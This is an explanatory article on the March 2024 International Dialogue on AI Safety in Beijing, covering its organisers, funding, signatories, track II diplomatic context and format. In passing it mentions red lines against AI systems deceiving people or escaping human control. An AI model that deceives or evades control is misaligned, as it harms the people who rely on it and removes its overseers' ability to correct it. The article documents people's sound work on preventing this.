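# The International Dialogue on AI Safety in Beijing, March 2024: organisers, participants and format

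## What was the Beijing meeting, and what led to it?

The second International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS-Beijing) was a two-day meeting of AI scientists and governance experts from China and Western countries, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The Safe AI Forum (SAIF) organised it with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-funded research institute, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), published a week later. SAIF was then a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that publishes the newsletter AI Safety in China, counted 24 signatories to the resulting *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. A red line is something that, by agreement, no AI system should do and no developer should build one to do. The signatories named five,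 including deception and cyberattacks.

The Beijing meeting came five months after the first dialogue, which Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened in England in October 2023. Bengio and Russell were from Western universities, and Yao and Zhang were from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The meetings have continued since. *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), a news item from Yao's institute, Tsinghua IIIS, lists five of them, the latest in London.

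### Talks outside official channels

Diplomacy specialists call this kind of meeting a track II dialogue, in which people discuss matters between states but speak for themselves, not their governments. Joseph Montville, then at the US State Department, coined the term in 1981 to distinguish such contacts from track I, the official business of diplomats and heads of state. *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, published by the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, adds a middle category, track 1.5, in which government representatives join outside experts in a less formal setting than a negotiation.

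Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) describe IDAIS as track II diplomacy that complements official efforts. Saad Siddiqui, the first author, works for SAIF, so this is close to the organisers' own description. The label fits the first day in Beijing better than the second, when the scientists met senior Chinese officials. The second day comes closer to track 1.5 under NTI's definitions. Concordia AI also found UK government officials among the signatories.

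Participants in a track II meeting can speak frankly and try out ideas, but they cannot commit a government to anything. The meetings also keep a channel open between countries when official relations are strained or have stopped. Officials sometimes later take up what the unofficial talks began. NTI gives the example of the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which grew out of track II discussions.

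The fullest case for trying this with AI safety is in *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023). Fynn Heide was the press contact for the first IDAIS meeting and later co-founded SAIF. Guest and colleagues began with the United States and China, which are both among the leaders in building powerful AI but have such a strained relationship that they are unlikely to cooperate on safety by default. Developers or officials in each country may then hold back on safety measures because they expect the other country not to match them. That expectation becomes harder to sustain if experts from both countries say publicly that they fear the same dangers. Guest and colleagues also favoured starting with technical subjects, which have clearer right answers than political ones. People who have solved a technical problem together may find it easier to talk about policy later.

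They also saw dangers. Critics at home might accuse participants of improper dealings with an adversary, and a conversation about safety could spread know-how for building more powerful systems. They warned against exaggerating this leakage, since a researcher who wants to share such know-how can already publish a paper, but policymakers may be harder to reassure. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), published two months after the Beijing meeting, lists subjects that participants could discuss with little risk of giving away sensitive information, including agreement on red lines. It also acknowledges that some US policymakers have a different objection, which a careful agenda does not address, that Washington has to make concessions to China just to get a dialogue.

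The choice of Beijing departed from the advice that Heide had co-written. Guest and colleagues recommended a relatively neutral location, such as Singapore or Switzerland. Beijing was not neutral, and the involvement of a state-funded partner made it less so. Meeting there did put senior Chinese officials within easy reach, whether or not the organisers chose it for that reason.

The think tank Chatham House later cited the meeting in *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) as evidence that scientist-led talks can continue despite geopolitical rivalry. The meeting is reasonable evidence of that, but it does not show whether governments will act on what scientists agree. Chatham House said the value of such talks depends on how well their findings reach policymakers, and warned that politicians can co-opt independent experts or use them as scapegoats.

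### The Pugwash precedent

Supporters of IDAIS often compare it to the Pugwash Conferences, which grew out of a manifesto on the danger of nuclear weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell published the manifesto in July 1955. Its eleven signatories, including Albert Einstein, who signed shortly before his death, were scientists and intellectuals who called on colleagues from East and West to meet. The businessman Cyrus Eaton offered to pay for a conference in his birthplace, the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia, and scientists met there in July 1957. The conferences continued through the Cold War and beyond. The Norwegian Nobel Committee (1995) divided that year's Peace Prize equally between the conferences and Joseph Rotblat, one of the manifesto's signatories, and praised the conferences for bringing scientists and decision-makers together across political divides.

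Nathan Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, drew the parallel with Pugwash at length after the third IDAIS meeting, in Venice in September 2024. He credited Pugwash with influencing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the partial ban on nuclear tests, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the agreements against biological and chemical weapons. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting, so he is not a detached observer. The signatories in Beijing drew on the same history. They wrote, in a passage reproduced on the IDAIS pages, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, that during the Cold War "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" and that humanity needed to coordinate again.

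The record of Pugwash is more mixed than these appeals suggest. Guest and colleagues, who took it as their main model, repeated the more modest claim that the conferences contributed to the test ban and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. They also collected historians' evidence that some governments and groups avoided Pugwash's ideas because they thought it too friendly to communism, and others because they thought it too hostile. Eaton's money seems to have damaged its standing in the United States, where people regarded him as biased towards communism, and the Johnson administration avoided contact for fear of political attack.

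Chinese scientists played relatively little part in Pugwash, so it is mainly a precedent for dialogue with the Soviet Union. Soviet participants had closer links to their government than the Americans had to theirs, and Guest and colleagues expected the same imbalance in AI dialogues with China. They thought ties to the state might limit what Chinese participants could say and change how others understood them. The comparison is still useful, but Pugwash's history gives as much reason for caution about funding and reputation as it does for encouragement.

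### The first dialogue, at Ditchley Park

The first IDAIS meeting ran from 18 to 20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. More than 20 scientists and governance experts from China, the United States, Canada, Britain and other European countries took part, according to *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), a notice from Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang heads. FAR.AI says in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* that it organised and facilitated the event with the Ditchley Foundation, which hosts private conversations across political divides, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's research group at the University of California, Berkeley. The participants were to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and prepare for more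 cooperation.

Published accounts disagree about where and when the first dialogue took place. Gardels wrongly puts it at Bletchley Park; FAR.AI, CHAI and Zhang's institute all place it at Ditchley. The two places are easily confused because their names sound alike and the British government held an AI summit at Bletchley less than two weeks after the dialogue. FAR.AI's event list, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, has the right place but gives the date as 31 October. CHAI released the joint statement that day, and its *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) says that the meeting had taken place "earlier this month".

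Only some of the participants signed the first statement. CHAI listed 19 signatories, and the IDAIS pages now add a twentieth, Conor McGurk, who helped to develop the meeting and later co-founded SAIF with Heide. Four of the 19 held posts at Chinese institutions, including HongJiang Zhang, then chairman of BAAI, which later partnered with SAIF in Beijing.

In the statement, which Tsinghua AIR also published in Chinese, the signatories declared that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They had two kinds of danger in view. People could misuse advanced systems, for instance to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and future systems might escape human control altogether. Most of what they asked for was addressed to governments:

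- Governments should require registration of every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and models derived from them.
- They should monitor large data centres, keep track of AI incidents and make the developers of the most advanced models submit to independent audits.
- Developers should share their risk assessments with the authorities, along with their predictions of how their systems will behave.
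- Leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budget on safety, and government agencies should fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

They also wanted the international community to create a process for coordinating on advanced AI.

The Ditchley signatories' most important recommendation for the Beijing meeting was to define clear red lines for AI systems. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with all its copies, and governments would cooperate to ensure that such a shutdown was always possible. Before deployment, and during training for the most advanced models, developers would have to satisfy regulators that their systems would not cross the lines. Russell said in CHAI's release that developers who could not show that their systems were safe could not build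 or deploy them.

At Ditchley, the signatories described a mechanism for enforcing red lines but did not say what the red lines were. The Beijing meeting addressed this by naming particular kinds of behaviour and use.

Signing such a text shows broad support, but not necessarily agreement with every figure in it. HongJiang Zhang signed the Ditchley and Beijing statements, which both contain the demand for a third of research spending. Within weeks of the Beijing meeting, he publicly recommended at least 10 or 15 per cent. Concordia AI, which reported his remarks in AI Safety in China, noted that Ya-Qin Zhang had also publicly called for less than the third he had signed up to.

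### Official diplomacy between the two meetings

CHAI released the Ditchley statement one day before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On 1 November 2023 the government announced the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged the opportunities and risks of the most advanced AI and the need to work together on them. The countries included the United States and China (UK government, 2023). Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, attended the summit for China.

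China joined a general statement about risk at the summit but took no part in the second day's discussion of safety testing, which was held among a smaller group of governments and AI companies. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and several European countries as participants, but not China. Scientists from both sides had already gone into more practical detail at Ditchley.

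Two weeks later, on 15 November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their governments should open talks on AI. Unofficial contacts had prepared the way. Orange Wang, in *Unofficial exchanges soared ahead of Xi-Biden meeting to smooth path for talks*, reported a surge of track II meetings between Chinese and American scholars in the weeks before the summit. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes an older series of meetings, on AI and national security, that the Washington think tank had held over five years with a centre at Tsinghua University. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and the retired US general John Allen had started the series. Xiao and Zhu, in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, recall that the two teams held two dialogues a year even at the lowest point in relations, and chose third countries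 for in-person meetings.

The participants in that channel were mostly security specialists concerned with military AI, whereas computer scientists convened IDAIS to discuss systems that might escape control. Fu Ying took part in both and signed the Beijing statement. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the older dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

IDAIS-Beijing took place after Biden and Xi had agreed to government talks on AI but before those talks began. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reported that American and Chinese envoys first met for the talks in Geneva in May 2024, two months after the scientists met in Beijing. Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (roughly, "China and the US should advance AI safety together"), wrote that the two countries had held no formal dialogue on AI since Geneva, although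 President Donald Trump and Xi had agreed in May 2026 to resume it. By then IDAIS had met three more times, in Venice, Shanghai and London.

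## Who organised, convened and hosted it?

The Safe AI Forum (SAIF) organised the Beijing meeting when it was probably only a few months old. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded it after the Ditchley dialogue. It began in 2023 as a fiscally sponsored project of FAR.AI, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). In fiscal sponsorship, an established charity provides a legal and financial home for a new project that does not yet have its own charity. FAR.AI provided the legal home and strategic advice for the Beijing meeting.

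Heide, a China specialist, had studied technical progress and AI policy in China as a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). His FAR.AI profile, *Fynn Heide*, also lists earlier research on Chinese data and technology policy at the consultancies Sinolytics and Trivium China and at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank. McGurk came from the technology industry. According to *Conor McGurk*, he led a team of engineers at Meta that worked on data transparency and academic partnerships, and had been a technology strategy consultant at Deloitte. Heide became SAIF's executive director and McGurk its managing director. Neither was a senior AI scientist, which probably helps explain why the dialogues relied on better-known people to convene them.

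Besides the dialogues, SAIF now conducts research on AI governance, advises other non-profits and runs workshops, according to the Safe AI Forum's *Our mission*. Saad Siddiqui, one of its policy researchers, has a master's degree from Tsinghua and worked at GovAI on areas where China and the West might cooperate on AI safety, according to his profile, *Saad Siddiqui*.

FAR.AI gives two dates for SAIF's independence, both after the Beijing meeting. It announced the separation on 1 May 2025, but its event list, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, puts it in the second half of 2024. The most likely explanation is that the separation took several months. SAIF's own charity, the Safe Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute, received a grant dated 2024, yet FAR.AI still described SAIF as a fiscally sponsored project in its end-of-year newsletter, *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review*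 (2024). The two organisations remain close, and Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, joined SAIF's board in a personal capacity.

### Who paid for the meeting

Neither SAIF, FAR.AI nor BAAI appears to have said publicly who paid for the Beijing meeting. Several donors have disclosed grants to SAIF or to the dialogues in general:

- Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, recommended two grants totalling $1,167,513 for SAIF's work on AI policy, according to Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum operating expenses*.
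- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $500,000 in 2024 for general support of IDAIS. The grant appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee*, a list of grants that the committee makes on its own initiative and not in response to applications.
- Advisers to the same fund recommended another $580,000 from Tallinn for SAIF in the second half of 2024. FAR.AI was to receive the money on SAIF's behalf, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).
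- The Packard Foundation, another US grant-maker, gave $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, as the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records.

These grants come to about $2.7 million, if the donors paid everything they listed. The Packard grants and the $580,000 from Tallinn came after the Beijing meeting. Tallinn's other grant could have come before or after it, since the fund gives only the year. The Open Philanthropy grants are the most plausible source of money for the Beijing meeting, but the notice does not mention it. In its annual review, published in March 2024, Open Philanthropy counted the Ditchley dialogue, an earlier meeting in the series, among the events to which its grantees had contributed.

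In the guide that Heide co-wrote before he founded SAIF, Guest and colleagues advised organisers to seek non-partisan funding, so that neither Americans nor Chinese would see a dialogue as biased against them. All the known donors are Western. BAAI may also have contributed, for instance by paying for the venue or local travel, but there is no public information either way.

### The four convenors

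Bengio, Russell, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who had convened the first dialogue, also convened the third in Venice, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, described them as the initiators of the series in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024; roughly, "AI safety is a 'global public good' and global cooperation is urgent"). Yao's institute, Tsinghua IIIS, calls them founding members.

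The main accounts of the Beijing meeting are FAR.AI's report, Concordia AI's summary and the series' own website, International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. None of them mentions convenors. All four men signed the Beijing statement, and they probably had the same role in Beijing as at the meetings before and after it, but this is an inference.

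The website is also unreliable for the posts people held at the time, because it shows later titles. For example, its list of Beijing signatories describes Geoffrey Hinton as a Nobel Prize winner, although he won the prize seven months after the meeting.

**Yoshua Bengio** was a professor at the Université de Montréal and headed Mila, the AI institute he had founded there. He had received the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. He was also chairing an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI that grew out of the British government's summit at Bletchley, which directly linked the unofficial talks to an official process. According to DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024), Bengio said that scientists do not know how to make artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across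 most intellectual tasks, safe, and that work on scientific and political solutions should start immediately. In FAR.AI's report, he added that the leading AI countries "need to collaborate to better understand and mitigate those risks".

**Stuart Russell** was a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and the founder of CHAI, which had helped to run the first dialogue. Chinese readers would have known him as the author of the standard textbook on AI, and Tsinghua AIR introduced him that way in its notice on the Ditchley meeting. After the first dialogue, he said that developers should bear the burden of proof on safety.

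**Andrew Yao** was dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and, like Bengio, a Turing Award winner. DailyAI described him as one of China's most prominent computer scientists. FAR.AI's report on the Beijing dialogue contains no individual remarks from him, so the best evidence of his views at the time is the two statements he signed. His standing made it harder for people in China to dismiss the statements' warnings as a Western preoccupation.

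**Ya-Qin Zhang** was dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, according to the China Development Forum's introduction of him on 24 March 2024, two weeks after the dialogue. He had previously been president of Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, and had closer ties to Chinese industry than the other convenors. He had publicly supported a minimum level of spending on safety research. Chinese executives attended the second day of the dialogue, but it is not known whether Zhang helped to bring them.

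Both Chinese convenors were from Tsinghua, and SAIF's Chinese partner for the meeting was a separate institution.

### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

FAR.AI wrote in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that SAIF hosted the meeting "in collaboration with" BAAI, and later in the piece called the event a partnership between the two. It did not explain how they divided the work. BAAI would have been well placed to approach Chinese officials and company heads, and SAIF to bring in Western scientists, but neither has confirmed that they split the invitations this way.

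BAAI, known in Chinese as Zhiyuan, carries out AI research and builds large models. Guest and colleagues called it a quasi-government organisation, with funding from the central government and the city of Beijing, and a leading developer of the most advanced models. They thought it arguably had no equivalent in the United States. BAAI calls itself a private non-profit research institution in a statement quoted in ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. The two descriptions are compatible if "private" refers to its legal form, since an organisation outside the state can still depend on state money.

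HongJiang Zhang, a former chief executive of the software company Kingsoft, founded BAAI and was its first chairman. As far as is publicly known, he is not related to the convenor. Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, had succeeded him by the time of the Beijing meeting. The handover may have come before the Ditchley dialogue, because Tsinghua AIR's notice on that meeting listed HongJiang Zhang as an adviser to BAAI. The IDAIS website gives Wang Zhongyuan as BAAI's director. All three signed the Beijing statement.

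Premier Li Qiang visited BAAI on 13 March, two days after the dialogue ended, and talked about AI's importance for future economic development. Concordia AI's AI Safety in China reports that the head of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, had visited on 2 March. Both officials also visited Baidu, so the trips show interest in the leading developers of large models rather than in the dialogue. They suggest that SAIF had chosen a partner with good access to the government. BAAI's closeness to the government also made its leaders a clear example of the state ties that Guest and colleagues had worried about.

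BAAI does not appear to have published its own account of the meeting in Chinese. SAIF and FAR.AI have not given a reason for choosing Beijing. They may have chosen it because they had a partner there or because it offered access to officials. The dialogue coincided with the last two days of the annual session of China's national legislature, which ran from 5 to 11 March and brought much of the country's political leadership to the capital. The session may have made it easier or harder for the organisers to arrange meetings with officials. There is no evidence that they chose the dates because of it.

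### US restrictions on BAAI and the move to Shanghai

BAAI was not on any US export restriction list when it worked with SAIF. The Commerce Department added it to the Entity List a year later, effective 25 March 2025. The list covers organisations that the US government believes are acting, or might act, against its national security or foreign policy interests. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), officials accused BAAI and another organisation, Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, of acquiring and trying to acquire American products to support China's military modernisation. They wrote that the two had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes. The notice contains no supporting evidence and does not distinguish BAAI's alleged actions from the other organisation's.

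Exporters therefore need a licence to send BAAI anything covered by US export rules, including some products made abroad, and officials refuse applications by default. Removal from the list is difficult because a committee of several government departments can add an organisation by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one.

BAAI demanded that Washington reverse the decision. It argued that its work was open to everyone (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*), and said it had released nearly 100 datasets and about 200 models, which had been downloaded more than 600 million times. This does not answer the accusation, since armed forces can use openly available models too. BAAI also pointed to its part in international dialogues on AI safety, a general reference that seems to be the closest it has come to commenting publicly on its work with SAIF.

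The Entity List restricts exports and does not prohibit meetings, but an American non-profit would still have good reason to hesitate over a listed partner, if only because of how it would look in Washington. When IDAIS returned to China in July 2025, SAIF held the dialogue with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to the IDAIS website and a Chinese news report, *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉* (Gu, 2025). The change of city could by itself explain the change of partners, and SAIF does not appear to have linked it to the US listing. But the IDAIS website also lists nobody from BAAI among the Shanghai signatories, although HongJiang Zhang and Wang had signed the Venice statement in September 2024.

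## Who took part?

SAIF and BAAI do not appear to have published an attendance list for the Beijing meeting. The best evidence of who took part is the list of 24 people who signed the consensus statement, but a signature does not prove that someone was there. Gu reported, for example, that Bengio joined the 2025 Shanghai dialogue remotely and still signed its statement. People could also have signed after the Beijing meeting, because the group issued its statement in the following days, according to the Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks*.

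Some people attended these meetings without signing, as at Ditchley. In Beijing, Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, met the scientists on the second day but is not among the signatories.

FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* names seven signatories as participants: Bengio, Yao, Hinton, HongJiang Zhang, Huang Tiejun, Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield. Hinton's presence is doubtful. Most of the other 17 signatories probably attended too, especially Fynn Heide and Adam Gleave, who ran the two organisations behind the meeting.

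### The 24 signatories

The IDAIS website shows later titles, so an asterisk marks a post that appears only there and may have changed since March 2024.

| Group | Signatory | Post in March 2024 | Signed at Ditchley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | Yoshua Bengio | Professor, Université de Montréal | Yes |
| Scientist | Geoffrey Hinton | Professor emeritus, University of Toronto* | No |
| Scientist | Stuart Russell | Professor, University of California, Berkeley | Yes |
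| Scientist | Dawn Song | Professor, University of California, Berkeley* | Yes |
| Scientist | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Assistant professor, Massachusetts Institute of Technology* | Yes |
| Scientist | Kwok-Yan Lam | Professor, Nanyang Technological University, Singapore* | No |
| Scientist | Andrew Yao | Dean, Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, Tsinghua University | Yes |
| Scientist | Ya-Qin Zhang | Dean, Institute for AI Industry Research, Tsinghua University | Yes |
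| Scientist | Zeng Yi | Professor, Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Yes |
| Scientist | Yang Yaodong | Assistant professor, Peking University* | No |
| BAAI leader | HongJiang Zhang | Founding chairman | Yes |
| BAAI leader | Huang Tiejun | Chairman | No |
| BAAI leader | Wang Zhongyuan | Director* | No |
| Governance scholar | Xue Lan | Dean, Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua University | No |
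| Governance scholar | Gillian Hadfield | Professor, University of Toronto | Yes |
| Governance scholar | Robert Trager | Director, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative* | No |
| Governance scholar | Toby Ord | Senior researcher, University of Oxford* | No |
| Former diplomat | Fu Ying | Former vice minister of foreign affairs | No |
| Company figure | Zhang Peng | Chief executive, Zhipu AI* | No |
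| Company figure | Li Hang | Head of research, ByteDance* | No |
| Company figure | Tian Tian | Chief executive, RealAI* | No |
| Company figure | Edward Tian | Chairman, China Broadband Capital and AsiaInfo* | No |
| Organiser | Fynn Heide | Executive director, SAIF | Yes |
| Organiser | Adam Gleave | Chief executive, FAR.AI | Yes |

Another version of the IDAIS pages also lists Conor McGurk as a Beijing signatory, which would bring the total to 25. Concordia AI counted 24 in the spring of 2024, so the organisers probably added him later, as they seem to have done with the Ditchley list.

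Thirteen of the 24 signatories worked in China, compared with four of the 19 original signatories at Ditchley. All four signed again in Beijing, and nine more people from Chinese institutions and companies joined them. Seven of the other 15 Ditchley signatories also signed in Beijing. The eight who didn't sign again included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, and Karine Perset of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

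The Chinese group was larger than at Ditchley, and the location and choice of partner probably explain much of the increase. Over half of the group came from two institutions, with three signatories from BAAI and four from Tsinghua, so it was hardly a cross-section of Chinese opinion on AI.

The newcomers from outside China were Hinton, Trager, Ord and Lam. Lam was the only signatory from an institution outside China, North America and Britain. Trager's institute later became an organiser and co-hosted the London dialogue in April 2026, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026; roughly, "preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society").

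### Chinese companies, but no American ones

The biggest change from Ditchley was that people from Chinese business took part. Nobody from a commercial AI developer had signed the first statement. In Beijing, the signatories included Zhang Peng, whose company Zhipu AI builds large language models, and Li Hang of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Tian Tian, who ran the AI security start-up RealAI, and Edward Tian, a technology investor, also signed.

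Concordia AI singled out Zhang Peng and Li Hang in *AI Safety in China* because neither had previously expressed major concern about the dangers of the most advanced AI. Both signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which called on developers in their own industry to demonstrate convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines, and repeated the Ditchley demand on safety spending. Concordia AI pointed out that the statement was not binding and that neither of their companies had committed to any concrete measure.

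Zhipu made a commitment as a company two months later, at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. It joined other developers in promising to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for unacceptable risk, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Lee's company, 01.AI, signed the same commitments in 2025. The Beijing meeting may have encouraged both companies, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

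Zhipu also stayed involved in the dialogues. Its chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed the Venice statement in September 2024, although Zhang Peng did not. Tian Tian signed again in Shanghai in 2025. Li Hang and Edward Tian appear on neither list.

Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta signed in Beijing. Hinton had spent a decade at Google but no longer worked there. The first signatory from a leading American developer was Sam Bowman of Anthropic, in Venice. It is not known whether American companies declined an invitation from SAIF or were not invited. SAIF's stated policy of taking no money from corporate AI labs does not explain the American companies' absence, since employees of Chinese developers took part.

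The gap mattered because the red lines would have applied to American developers at least as much as to Chinese ones. However, the Financial Times reported that leading AI companies had met Chinese experts behind closed doors in the preceding months. Several large Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, were also missing from the list.

### The Chinese policy figures

Fu Ying and Xue Lan had the most experience of government among the Chinese signatories. Neither signed as a serving official, but both knew how to reach serving officials.

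Fu, the former vice foreign minister, had also been ambassador to Britain. She was one of the highest-ranking women in the foreign ministry's history, according to a study by Singer and colleagues published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. At Tsinghua she leads the Center for International Security and Strategy, the Chinese partner in the older US–China dialogue on military AI. She had worked on AI safety before the Beijing meeting, and in 2019 led the drafting of a set of principles for AI, one of which was that it should be safe and controllable.

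Fu and Bengio had both signed the Beijing and Venice statements by February 2025, but they still disagreed on some issues. On a panel with Bengio in Paris that month, Fu made fun of the international safety report he had led, according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. They also differed over openly released models. Bengio has warned that releasing increasingly powerful systems openly could have catastrophic results. Fu argued that openness makes problems easier to find, though she accepted that it may also make misuse easier.

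Xue was an academic who had also formally advised the Chinese government. Singer and colleagues describe him as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He had also chaired a Ministry of Science and Technology advisory body that in 2021 published ethical norms, which included keeping AI under human control at all times.

About a week after the dialogue, Xue told the magazine China Newsweek that countries had an obvious common interest in preventing a loss of control over AI. He suggested they could agree on minimum safety rules, much as they have for civil aviation, and leave the risks of everyday use to national governments. Concordia AI thought his remarks that month were probably his strongest public statements on AI safety so far. His proposal is close to red lines, but he may well have held these views before the meeting.

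Two of the scientists also had political standing. Xi Jinping has written Yao a public letter praising his scientific work. Zeng Yi sits on a national committee that helps shape China's AI governance policies, and he has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks.

Fu, Xue, Yao and Zeng later helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), according to Singer and colleagues. Its founders launched it in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and other countries. It is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua and BAAI, and its main job so far has been to represent China abroad. Fu said it had government support. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that an official from the National Development and Reform Commission publicly confirmed this in July 2025.

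The association is good evidence that SAIF had brought in people who could get things done in Beijing, but weaker evidence that the dialogue itself had influence. Singer and colleagues trace the association mainly to the Bletchley summit and the example of the British and American institutes. They consider its members a minority in a Chinese policy debate that remains focused on economic growth, and they found little sign that the association itself tests Chinese models. Oliver Guest, one of the three, had written the 2023 guide to AI safety dialogues with Heide, so the study is not fully independent of SAIF's circle.

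### The officials and executives on the second day

Much less is known about the people who met the scientists on the second day. FAR.AI called them "senior Chinese officials and CEOs", and the Financial Times confirmed that Chinese government officials took part. Neither gave the attendees' names, the officials' ministries or how many people came, so "senior" could have meant a minister, a vice minister or the head of a department.

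Chinese officials sometimes meet foreign scientists openly. When Hinton was in Shanghai in July 2025, he met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a Politburo member, and Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI could name both men because official accounts of the meetings existed. No such account of the Beijing session seems to exist.

Kai-Fu Lee is the only chief executive FAR.AI named. The IDAIS website's account of the day is almost identical but omits his name. Zhang Peng and Tian Tian were also chief executives, so the "CEOs" may have included people who had already taken part on the first day.

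### Was Hinton in Beijing?

FAR.AI listed Hinton among the "attendees" in Beijing, but he probably did not travel there. Liang and Chen (2025) wrote in *Geoffrey Hinton’s first China visit* that he first went to China in July 2025, for the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI, which had staff at the conference, said the trip "appears to be" his first visit.

A third report, Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025), called the WAIC trip Hinton's first visit to China to speak at a public event. This is more compatible with an earlier trip to the Beijing dialogue, which was private. But the report also mentioned a long-standing back problem that makes it almost impossible for him to sit, which would be a good reason to avoid long flights.

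FAR.AI's description of the Venice meeting in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* again lists Hinton among the attendees. But he took part remotely, according to a New York Times report by Meaghan Tobin, republished in Portside's *Sunday Science*. FAR.AI evidently counted people who joined remotely as attendees, which helps explain its wording about Beijing.

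Accounts of the Beijing meeting from outside the organising group, including those of the Financial Times and Concordia AI, call Hinton a signatory but do not say he was there. He most likely joined by video or only signed the statement, but no source says which.

### The reported British officials

Concordia AI also wrote in its newsletter that "UK government officials" were among the Beijing signatories, but the current list contains none. Trager and Ord worked in Britain, but at a university.

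It seems unlikely that the organisers removed names at an official's request. The total is still 24 without McGurk, so they would have had to replace every official they removed.

Concordia AI more probably made a mistake. It may have confused the Beijing list with the one from Ditchley, which included Sana Khareghani, a former head of the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. It may also have been thinking of Bengio because of his work on the British-backed safety report. British officials could have attended without signing, but there is no other evidence that they did.

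## How were the two days run, and what did they produce?

The scientists and governance experts met at the Aman Summer Palace, a hotel in Beijing. They talked among themselves on the first day and agreed on a statement, then presented it to Chinese officials and chief executives on the second. Two paragraphs in FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* provide most of the public information about the programme, and the IDAIS website repeats them with small changes. The organisers do not appear to have released an agenda, a list of speakers or minutes.

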